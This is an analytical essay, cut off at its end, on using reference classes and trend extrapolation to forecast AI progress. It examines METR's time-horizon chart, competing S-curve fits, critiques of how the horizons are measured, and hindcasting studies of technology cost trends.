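# Using past exponential episodes and false alarms to forecast AI progress

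## What is a reference class, and why is the choice disputed for AI?

Reference class forecasting starts from the record of similar past cases, which are called the reference class. To predict how long a railway will take to build, or whether a new drug will pass its trials, a forecaster looks at how earlier railways or drugs turned out and uses that record as a first estimate. The method works best when the class is large and nobody doubts what belongs in it. AI has no such class, because no earlier technology is clearly the same kind of thing, and people who argue about AI's future cite very different precedents.

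One precedent is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a blog post called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, again". He likened people who doubt that AI will keep improving to the officials and commentators of early 2020, who treated a pandemic as a remote possibility while case counts were doubling. The comparison reached a wider audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI* by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup and thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

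Others point to the dot-com crash, the collapse of internet companies' share prices that began in 2000. Smith (2025) drew that parallel in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, a day after Schrittwieser's post appeared. In November 2026, Grotteria and Othen estimated a 97% chance that AI is in a financial bubble, based on a study of 170 years of financial journalism (*New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*).

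Past panics provide a different answer to Schrittwieser. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares warnings about AI with a century of predictions that civilisation was about to end, from the gas war that Europeans feared after 1918 to the third world war that Hans Morgenthau, in 1979, thought nothing could prevent. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) similarly compares them with doomsday predictions about earlier inventions.

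The outcome of each precedent is already known. The pandemic arrived, share prices fell, and the predicted end of the world did not happen. So the choice of reference class largely determines the forecast.

### Growth, doubling and levelling off

The pandemic comparison relies on exponential growth, which means growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 10% a week reaches 110 after one week, 121 after two and 133 after three, so the weekly increase keeps getting larger. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, stays the same as long as the percentage does. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends the "rule of 72", which estimates the doubling time in weeks as 72 divided by the percentage growth per week. At 10% a week that gives 7.2 weeks (the exact figure is 7.3). Ten doublings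 multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so at this pace 100 becomes roughly 100,000 in about 73 weeks. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t.

Few things can grow exponentially forever. Many follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The logistic curve is the usual mathematical version. For example, a quantity that starts at 1, doubles every week at first, and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after five weeks, where pure exponential growth would reach 32. After ten weeks it reaches 506 against 1,024, and after fifteen, 970 against 32,768. A logistic curve stops accelerating at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, which in this example comes at about week ten. Someone who had only the first five weeks of figures, with ordinary measurement error, could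 not have told the two curves apart. People look to past cases largely because they are uncertain which curve AI is on.

### The textbook committee

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained reference classes with a story about himself. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, he recalls writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group at the Hebrew University some fifty years earlier. The work was going well when he asked everyone to write down, independently, when they would hand a finished book to the Ministry of Education. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, who had given a similar estimate, how other teams at this stage had fared. The expert said that about 40% never finished, and that he could not recall any that had finished in less than seven or eight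 years. He rated their own team slightly below average. *The outside view*, by Collins, retells the version in Kahneman's 2011 book and reports that the team delivered the textbook after eight years and nobody ever used it.

The estimates the group wrote on the slips were the inside view, a forecast from the details and causes of the case, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the team's sense of its own pace. The expert's later answer was the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, and the 40% was a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class with a given outcome. If ten teams start and four give up, the base rate of failure is 40%. Kahneman was struck that the expert held both views without connecting them, and he admits that he himself "idiotically" did nothing with the answer.

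A forecaster can combine the two views, and Dan Lovallo and Kahneman gave a worked example in 2003, which Collins quotes. A studio executive guesses that a film will sell $95 million worth of tickets, while similar films average $40 million. The executive's forecasts correlate with actual results at 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The estimate should fall between the guess and the average, and closer to the average the less reliable the executive is. Lovallo and Kahneman arrive at $62 million, but they seem to have applied the correlation backwards. They move the guess 60% of the way to the average, so even a perfect forecaster's guess would be replaced by the average. The usual correction keeps 60% of the gap between the guess and the average, which gives 40 + 0.6 × 55, or $73 million.

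All of this assumes that the class is known. Lovallo and Kahneman also describe a chemical company that wants to build an olefin plant with a new processing technology. Its managers would naturally compare the plant with existing olefin plants, but other kinds of chemical plants that also used untried technology may be a better guide, because novelty may matter more to the outcome than the product. This is an example of the reference class problem, in which one case belongs to many classes with different base rates and the data don't determine which to use. Kahneman advised using more than one class and thinking harder if the results differ.

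Possible reference classes for AI lead to very different forecasts. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists the industrial revolution, the computer revolution, biological evolution, whole economies, and the arrival of CRISPR gene editing as candidates. It suggests averaging three to five historical examples. Its illustration uses one case each from language models, nuclear technology and CRISPR to infer that dangerous capabilities often emerge two to five years after a breakthrough. Three other cases could easily give a different figure. The textbook separates this kind of forecasting from extending a trend in AI's own data, such as the 4.2-fold yearly growth it reports in the computing power behind leading models. Schrittwieser's comparison combines the two by using a past case to argue that people should trust an AI trend.

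### The time horizon

The argument centres on the trend in time horizons, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR gives each model a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks while being timed. It then fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the time the humans needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon thus has about even odds on tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how hard the task is, and that models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The tasks are also tidier than most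 jobs. They are self-contained, a program can grade them, and the people who set the times start without prior context, as a new hire would. The estimates are also rough. One of the original study's main authors notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to operate a computer by sight. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the task suite to measure well, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is still fast and is getting harder to measure.

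### Three claims in one comparison

People who compare AI to February 2020 or the dot-com crash tend to make several claims at once. For example, the notes to GetPodcast's *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, an interview with Schrittwieser, combine in one sentence a measurement, that task lengths double every three to four months, with the prediction that this will lead to agents that work a full day autonomously by 2026 and have expert-level breadth by 2027. METR rejects the interpretation of task length as the time an agent can work autonomously.

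The reference class for a claim that a measured growth rate will persist is the set of past measured growth trends, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The relevant fact about each trend is how long it kept its pace. A rate can also fail to persist because it rises. In November 2026 METR reported, in a heavily redacted study, that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

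The claim that the growth will reach a level that matters is a separate one, and it needs a threshold. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and the level that matters is a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. The horizon must then double 6.4 times, which takes a little over two years if it doubles every four months and 3.7 years if it doubles every seven. This calculation is only meaningful if the measure tracks what people care about, and Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does not. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in work inside the two companies. For matching models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

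If the gap between benchmark results and real work stayed constant, it would only mean a delay of about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, the two are growing at different rates, and continued growth on benchmarks guarantees little about real work. His comparison is limited because it reconstructs METR's measure from another index of model scores, and because its real-work data include little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. METR's new tests still lend him some support. Newsroom America reports that METR staff scored evaluations designed by AI models and judged none of them useful. The past cases that help here are earlier measures of technical performance, together with what changed in practice once scores got high.

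People can accept that growth is happening and still reject a warning's call to act on it. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, responded to Shumer nine days after his essay. They agreed that AI now completes complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but disputed nearly everything he concluded from this. They argued that an essay that opens with a pandemic is bound to frighten people, and that frightened people press legislators to restrict AI. They preferred a tax credit for on-the-job training and laws that protect access to computing. Most of Shumer's advice to individuals was modest, such as spending an hour a day with a good model, building some savings, and being cautious about new debt.

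Whether to heed a warning depends as much on cost as on probability. A precaution that costs $1 and would avert a $50 loss is worth taking at any probability above 2%, so a person may think a warning will probably prove false and still heed it. A precaution that costs half as much as the loss is worth taking only if the probability is above 50%. The relevant reference class is past warnings, with a record of the losses from heeding them and from ignoring them.

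Grotteria and Othen's bubble estimate concerns asset prices and is only indirectly relevant to these claims, for example if a crash cut off funding for computing.

### Hits, false alarms, missed alarms and silence

A warning and the event it concerns can combine in four ways. If the warning sounds and the event comes, that is a hit. If the warning sounds and nothing comes, it is a false alarm. An event that comes without a warning, or after a warning that people ignored, is a missed alarm. Where there was no warning and no event, the outcome is a correct silence, which hardly anyone remembers. Consider an invented river town with a flood siren, over 1,000 days:

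| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Siren sounds** | 8 hits | 32 false alarms |
| **Siren silent** | 2 missed alarms | 958 correct silences |

Four out of five sirens were false alarms, and residents who know only that figure may well stop listening. But the siren sounded before eight of the ten floods, and the chance of a flood was 20% on days when it sounded, compared with 0.2% on days when it did not.

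In the study behind the 97% estimate, researchers found that financial writers warn of bubbles far too often, a habit they call "crying wolf". Wilkins (2026) describes the study in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The researchers used a language model to analyse about 796,000 articles from *The Economist* and score those with a substantive discussion of financial markets for signs of a bubble. Warnings much more intense than the magazine's own past level were still informative, and the resulting index picked out the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis.

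Real warnings are harder to classify in the table than sirens are. A prediction that comes true after everyone ignored it is a success for the forecaster but a missed alarm for everyone else. A warning that people heed may prevent the event it predicts and then look false. Mueller counts Morgenthau's world war among the failed prophecies, but he also quotes with approval the view that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If the fear of nuclear war helped them decide, the prophecy contributed to its own failure. Mueller also notices a difficulty with warnings that carry a probability. People who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say they were 90% right if it doesn't happen.

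His list also contains only false alarms. It can't give a base rate, however long it gets, because it leaves out the hits and the missed alarms. Early 2020 can't give one either, because it is a single case.

A false alarm can be a warning that AI is about to stall, as well as a warning that it is about to suddenly accelerate. When Shumer wrote in February 2026, people had been arguing for more than a year over whether AI was "hitting a wall". Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Warnings in spring 2025 of an imminent stall were therefore false alarms.

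Forecasts have also erred toward optimism. Todd found the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Naam criticizes the take-off warnings more heavily, estimating that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, implied time horizons more than 110 times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. Both may be right, because Todd assessed forecasts of AI progress broadly and Naam looked at the length of the tasks that AI completes on the job.

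The warnings of a stall and of a sudden acceleration could also both be wrong. If a two-hour time horizon kept doubling every four months for three more years, it would reach about a thousand hours without either happening.

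## Can early data tell an exponential from a curve about to flatten?

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year for as long as the pace holds. The early part of an S-curve shows nearly the same pace, so what matters is how soon the figures would reveal a slowdown. For the logistic curve there is an exact answer. Its formula is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and r is the growth rate at the very start. To find the growth rate at any later time, write u for e^(−r(t − t₀)), so that f = K/(1 + u). The slope of u is −ru, which makes the slope of f equal to rKu/(1 + u)². Dividing by f leaves r × u/(1 + u), and u/(1 + u) is the same as 1 − f/K. The growth rate is therefore

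f′/f = r(1 − f/K)

The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. It is 99% of its initial value when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, and half its initial value at the inflection point. The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months, so r is about 0.173 per month. The last column compares the curve with the exponential it initially followed.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current rate | Time to inflection point | Shortfall from the exponential |
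|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 26.5 months | 1% |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 17.0 months | 5% |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 12.7 months | 10% |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6.3 months | 25% |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 0 | 50% |

At a tenth of its ceiling, the curve still doubles every 4.4 months, yet the inflection point is less than 13 months away. METR's data are too noisy to show so small a change in the doubling time. Its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a model with a true horizon of 100 minutes might be measured anywhere between 50 and 200, and a 10% shortfall would be too small to detect. Combining many models gives a more precise doubling time, but still not precise enough. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, and both 4.0 and 4.4 lie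 well inside it. With an interval that wide, the slowdown would become visible only at about a quarter of the ceiling, six months before the inflection point.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the slowdown. Early on, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to f ≈ K × e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt). Doubling K and moving t₀ one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged. A low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later therefore produce nearly the same early data, so the estimated ceiling depends on tiny differences. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve to its trend partly because small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

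The same reanalysis fits four shapes to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. Steady growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, the accelerating curves reach it in November 2027 and January 2028, and the S-curve almost never reaches it.

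### The Wharton paper

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown was already under way. They reanalysed METR's published results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

METR had estimated a horizon for each model and fitted an exponential by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). METR had also tried an S-curve and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the newer data, choosing its ceiling, steepness and midpoint to minimise the squared gap between the curve and METR's horizons. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They interpret the models released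 since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 as lying on the nearly straight middle section of the S.

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the data. It was 27.37 for the S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

They said their goal was to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential improvement plausible and described their method as an alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal. The version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, replaced the question in the original title with the claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. But its abstract keeps the same limited goal and adds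 a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Minutes or doublings

Most of the gap between 27 and 340 comes from the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of minutes. Ge and colleagues then scored both in minutes, a comparison they themselves call "not fair". The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers where the exponential has two, and they scored both on the same AI models they had used for fitting.

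How much each model counts in a fit depends on whether errors are measured in minutes or in doublings. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by about 14 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. METR isn't sure whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. A curve that gives one when the truth is the other is wrong by a factor of six, but the miss is only 2.5 seconds and adds less than 0.002. Measured in minutes, the GPT-5 error therefore counts about 100,000 times as much as the GPT-2 error. Measured in doublings, the GPT-2 error is 2.6 and the GPT-5 error is 0.14, so after squaring, the GPT-2 error counts about 350 times as much.

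A fit in minutes is therefore mostly a fit to the newest models. Eight of the 15 models came out between September 2024 and November 2025, and over so short a period an exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve look much alike. Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage, so a test of whether that percentage is falling has to give each doubling the same weight. Minutes would be the right unit for predicting the next horizon to within a quarter of an hour.

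The logarithmic scale also suits the data because the errors grow with the horizon. If the estimate for GPT-5 is off by up to a factor of two, its true horizon could be anywhere from about 70 to 270 minutes. Typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes are both small compared with that range, so the difference between them is very weak evidence about which curve is right.

### What later models did to the fitted curve

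The S-curve predicted a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, which later models could test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so half the ceiling must lie near METR's time-horizon estimates from around June 2025, which were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted. METR added that model to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 289 minutes, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped in November. That reading was not conclusive, because its wide interval began well below 200 minutes. On 20 February 2026, two weeks after the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is more than 1.5 times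 the fitted ceiling. METR had by then moved to a larger set of tasks, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but not enough to explain so large a gap. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) uses the episode as its leading example of people predicting too early that a trend would flatten into an S-curve.

These readings rule out a plateau at 200 minutes but not one at 200 hours, and refitting the S-curve to the new data would give a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. They also don't show that METR's long-run exponential gives the right pace. Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's nearly five hours to a little over six in the two and a half months before Opus 4.6 came out. Six hours lies within the newer model's interval, so that single reading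 was compatible with both the old pace and a much faster one.

### Growth as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two parts. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, meaning the further training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Each part follows its own S-curve, and reasoning multiplies what the base model can do:

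horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fit determines the constants γ₁ and γ₂. On this account, base models improved exponentially as companies scaled them up, then flattened because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning took over just in time to keep the overall line straight.

They prove a theorem about a simplified version of this, a product of k identical S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, its growth slows as each component flattens. After the last, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so growth is essentially over.

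When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose there are three components, each doubling every 12 months. Their product doubles every four months while all three are growing, every six months after one flattens, and every 12 months after the second flattens. It stops growing when the third flattens. We can't tell from the early figures how many components there are or when each will flatten.

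Their fit to the METR data puts the inflection point of the base component at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning component at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The reasoning date is less reliable than the base date because it falls more than six months after the last model in the data. The fit had to infer it from data from before the inflection point, and METR's warning about unstable ceilings applies to that kind of estimate.

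The two-part model had a squared error of 203.69, lower than that of METR's exponential, though Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not rigorous because their model has more parameters. When they replaced the two S-curves with two exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.67, which they take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But the errors are again measured in minutes, so a curve that overshoots the newest models by an hour scores very badly even if its percentage errors are ordinary.

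They point out the more important limitation themselves. A model with two components that both level off must predict a plateau. Whether AI reaches one depends on whether a third component arrives, such as a new training method with as large an effect as reasoning had, and they leave that question to people who know the field. Forecasting from METR's trend therefore assumes that such breakthroughs will keep coming, while forecasting from the two-part model assumes that they will stop. Astral Codex Ten has no theory of how breakthroughs arrive, so it falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

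The history of the trend gives some support to the idea of separate components. METR's doubling time was about seven months for the period from 2019 to early 2025, but about four months for the models released since 2024. A single logistic curve that began in 2019 can't speed up like that because its growth rate can only fall, and the same is true of the simplified product in the theorem. The fitted version can speed up, because its reasoning term starts near zero and multiplies everything else as it rises. The speed-up therefore fits Ge and colleagues' account that something new arrived in late 2024, but counts against the single S-curve with which they opened their paper.

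### The trend in November 2026

The latest evidence on the trend is METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, and the update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update came out four and a half months after Ge and colleagues' forecast and METR's exponential were due to diverge. In that time, an exponential that doubles every four months rises about 2.2-fold, only slightly more than the usual error in one reading. The evidence so far favours the exponential, but it covers only just over one doubling since that point.

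The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older suite, and others that are more open-ended. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. They failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely cause is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well where a program can check the result, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so the chart tracked the kind of work that this training improves fastest. Progress on such tasks could stay exponential while progress on other work is much slower, and the four-month pace may be a poor guide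 to when a model will be able to run a research project. Naam finds a widening gap between benchmarks and real work, which fits this explanation. For example, inside OpenAI, the length of task that models handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the METR chart would predict.

### How much the measure can bear

All of this depends on the horizons, which are themselves estimates. METR (2026) has each model attempt each task several times, typically eight, and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person:

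p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how sharply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's success rate changes with task length. It has no bearing on whether progress over time will level off.

The estimate can rest on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about AI timelines and the race between the United States and China from just 14 tasks. It also shows that the fitted curve can disagree with the raw results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, even though it solved about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, because it solved none of those that take two to four hours.

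Eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, because a model usually either can do a given task or can't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model passed every attempt at a task or failed every one 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

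Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, published the most thorough reanalysis of the chart in October 2026, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had assumed that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes people doubles, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Nguyen and Fithian questioned this assumption and instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, estimating its shape from the data. The curve was close to straight except for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one.

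Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always stand for equal gains. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. GPT-4, with a 4-minute horizon, is in the flat stretch, as are several models with horizons up to about 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The revised method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the METR-style baseline did, on all 12 scores computed.

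Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. Neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate a model's horizon, so the straight line over time is not built into either method. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled points almost matched METR's original chart. This suggests that the chart shows fairly accurately how steadily models have improved at this set of tasks, but is less reliable for judging what an improvement means in hours.

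Errors in the human times also affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using unrealistic tasks and timing a small, biased sample of its peers. If everyone METR timed took 50% too long, every horizon would be 50% too long and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

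An error that grows with task length is more dangerous because it would bend the curve, not just shift it. METR has no valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and relies on expert estimates instead, and these gaps are concentrated among the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on the Bayesian reanalysis, said about five in 30 of the longest tasks have real timings. If experts overestimate how long such tasks take, progress will appear to speed up with the newest models when it hasn't. One of METR's researchers has raised this possibility about the 2025 speed-up. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data needed to check.

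The relationship between human time and difficulty could also have new flat or steep stretches for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's older tasks reach. In a flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with task length, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen the horizon. In a steep stretch, the horizon would grow slowly even if the models kept improving at the same pace, and the chart would look like the top of an S-curve.

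## How long have measured growth trends lasted?

METR's chart can't show when its curve will flatten, but many other quantities have changed at a steady rate for decades, and some of those trends have since stopped. The best records are of costs. Companies, governments and market researchers have published yearly costs for products such as aluminium and computer memory. A researcher can use only the data up to, say, 1975 to forecast later costs with a simple rule, then compare the forecasts with what happened. This is called hindcasting, and it is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the data at once, because the later figures aren't used to make the forecasts.

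### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas would have predicted the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer. Each cost series had 10 to 39 consecutive years of annual data. One formula is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane production costs. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. The other four use the current year's output, combine two predictors, or apply Wright's law with a year's delay.

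Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), and cost falls as x^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports the same result from a later test, in which the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

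The laws would give different predictions only if production stopped growing at its usual pace. If AI progress depends on how much computing power companies use rather than on time, slower growth in computing power would slow the trend, and a forecast based only on release dates would miss the slowdown.

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecasting. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error is therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

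Forecast accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. Extra complexity made forecasts worse. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fit past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

### Why the errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wide the error band around such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost 10% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises 10%. Someone who instead draws a straight line through all the data assumes that the cost will return to the line.

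A forecast under this model starts at the latest figure and continues at the average past rate. Its expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes that went into the average, and τ is the number of years ahead. The term τ comes from the shocks, which partly cancel, so that by themselves they make the error grow with the square root of time. The term τ²/m comes from having the drift slightly wrong, a mistake that repeats every year without cancelling. It overtakes the shocks once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K from few data. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times K after one year and 7.7 times K after ten.

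Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 of 66 technologies that showed a statistically significant improvement. They made 6,391 hindcasts from these, each using only the previous five yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Bad years often followed bad years, so the shocks were not independent. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and chose its strength to match the errors. The good fit was partly a result of that choice, although one value had to fit all 20 forecast distances.

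The forecasts had no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the data series are long enough to test this.

They illustrate the method with solar modules, which had become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980 and cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their formula, with the extra term and 33 years of data, gives these prices in 2013 dollars:

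| Years after 2013 | Low end of 95% band | Middle forecast | High end of 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.55 | $0.74 | $1.01 |
| 5 | $0.19 | $0.50 | $1.28 |
| 10 | $0.07 | $0.30 | $1.29 |
| 17 (2030) | $0.02 | $0.15 | $1.18 |

After 33 years of steady price declines, the trend was the best single guess for what solar modules would cost in 2030, but the range around it was very wide. There was about a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much as in 2013.

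Farmer and Lafond's forecasts had smaller errors when they used 16 past changes instead of five, and the improvement was about as large as expected if each technology's drift is constant. For METR's chart, this supports giving considerable weight to the seven-month doubling time from the longer record, alongside the recent four-month pace, unless something did change in 2024.

This class is a limited guide to AI because technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and none of the 53 improved nearly as fast as the time horizon. The fastest, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months.

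The selection of the 53 technologies is the bigger worry. Farmer and Lafond selected them by whether they improved over their full records, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. The 13 they left out include crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A technology that improved for a while and then got worse could also be left out. They report that the results hardly depend on which series they include, but people also keep better records of technologies that succeed. So the class probably makes trends look more durable than they are.

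### The forecasting competitions

Other evidence supports expecting trends to fade. Since 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run the M-competitions, which test forecasting methods on the held-back ends of many real data series. The first competition used 1,001 series, the third (M3) used 3,003, and the fourth (M4) used 100,000.

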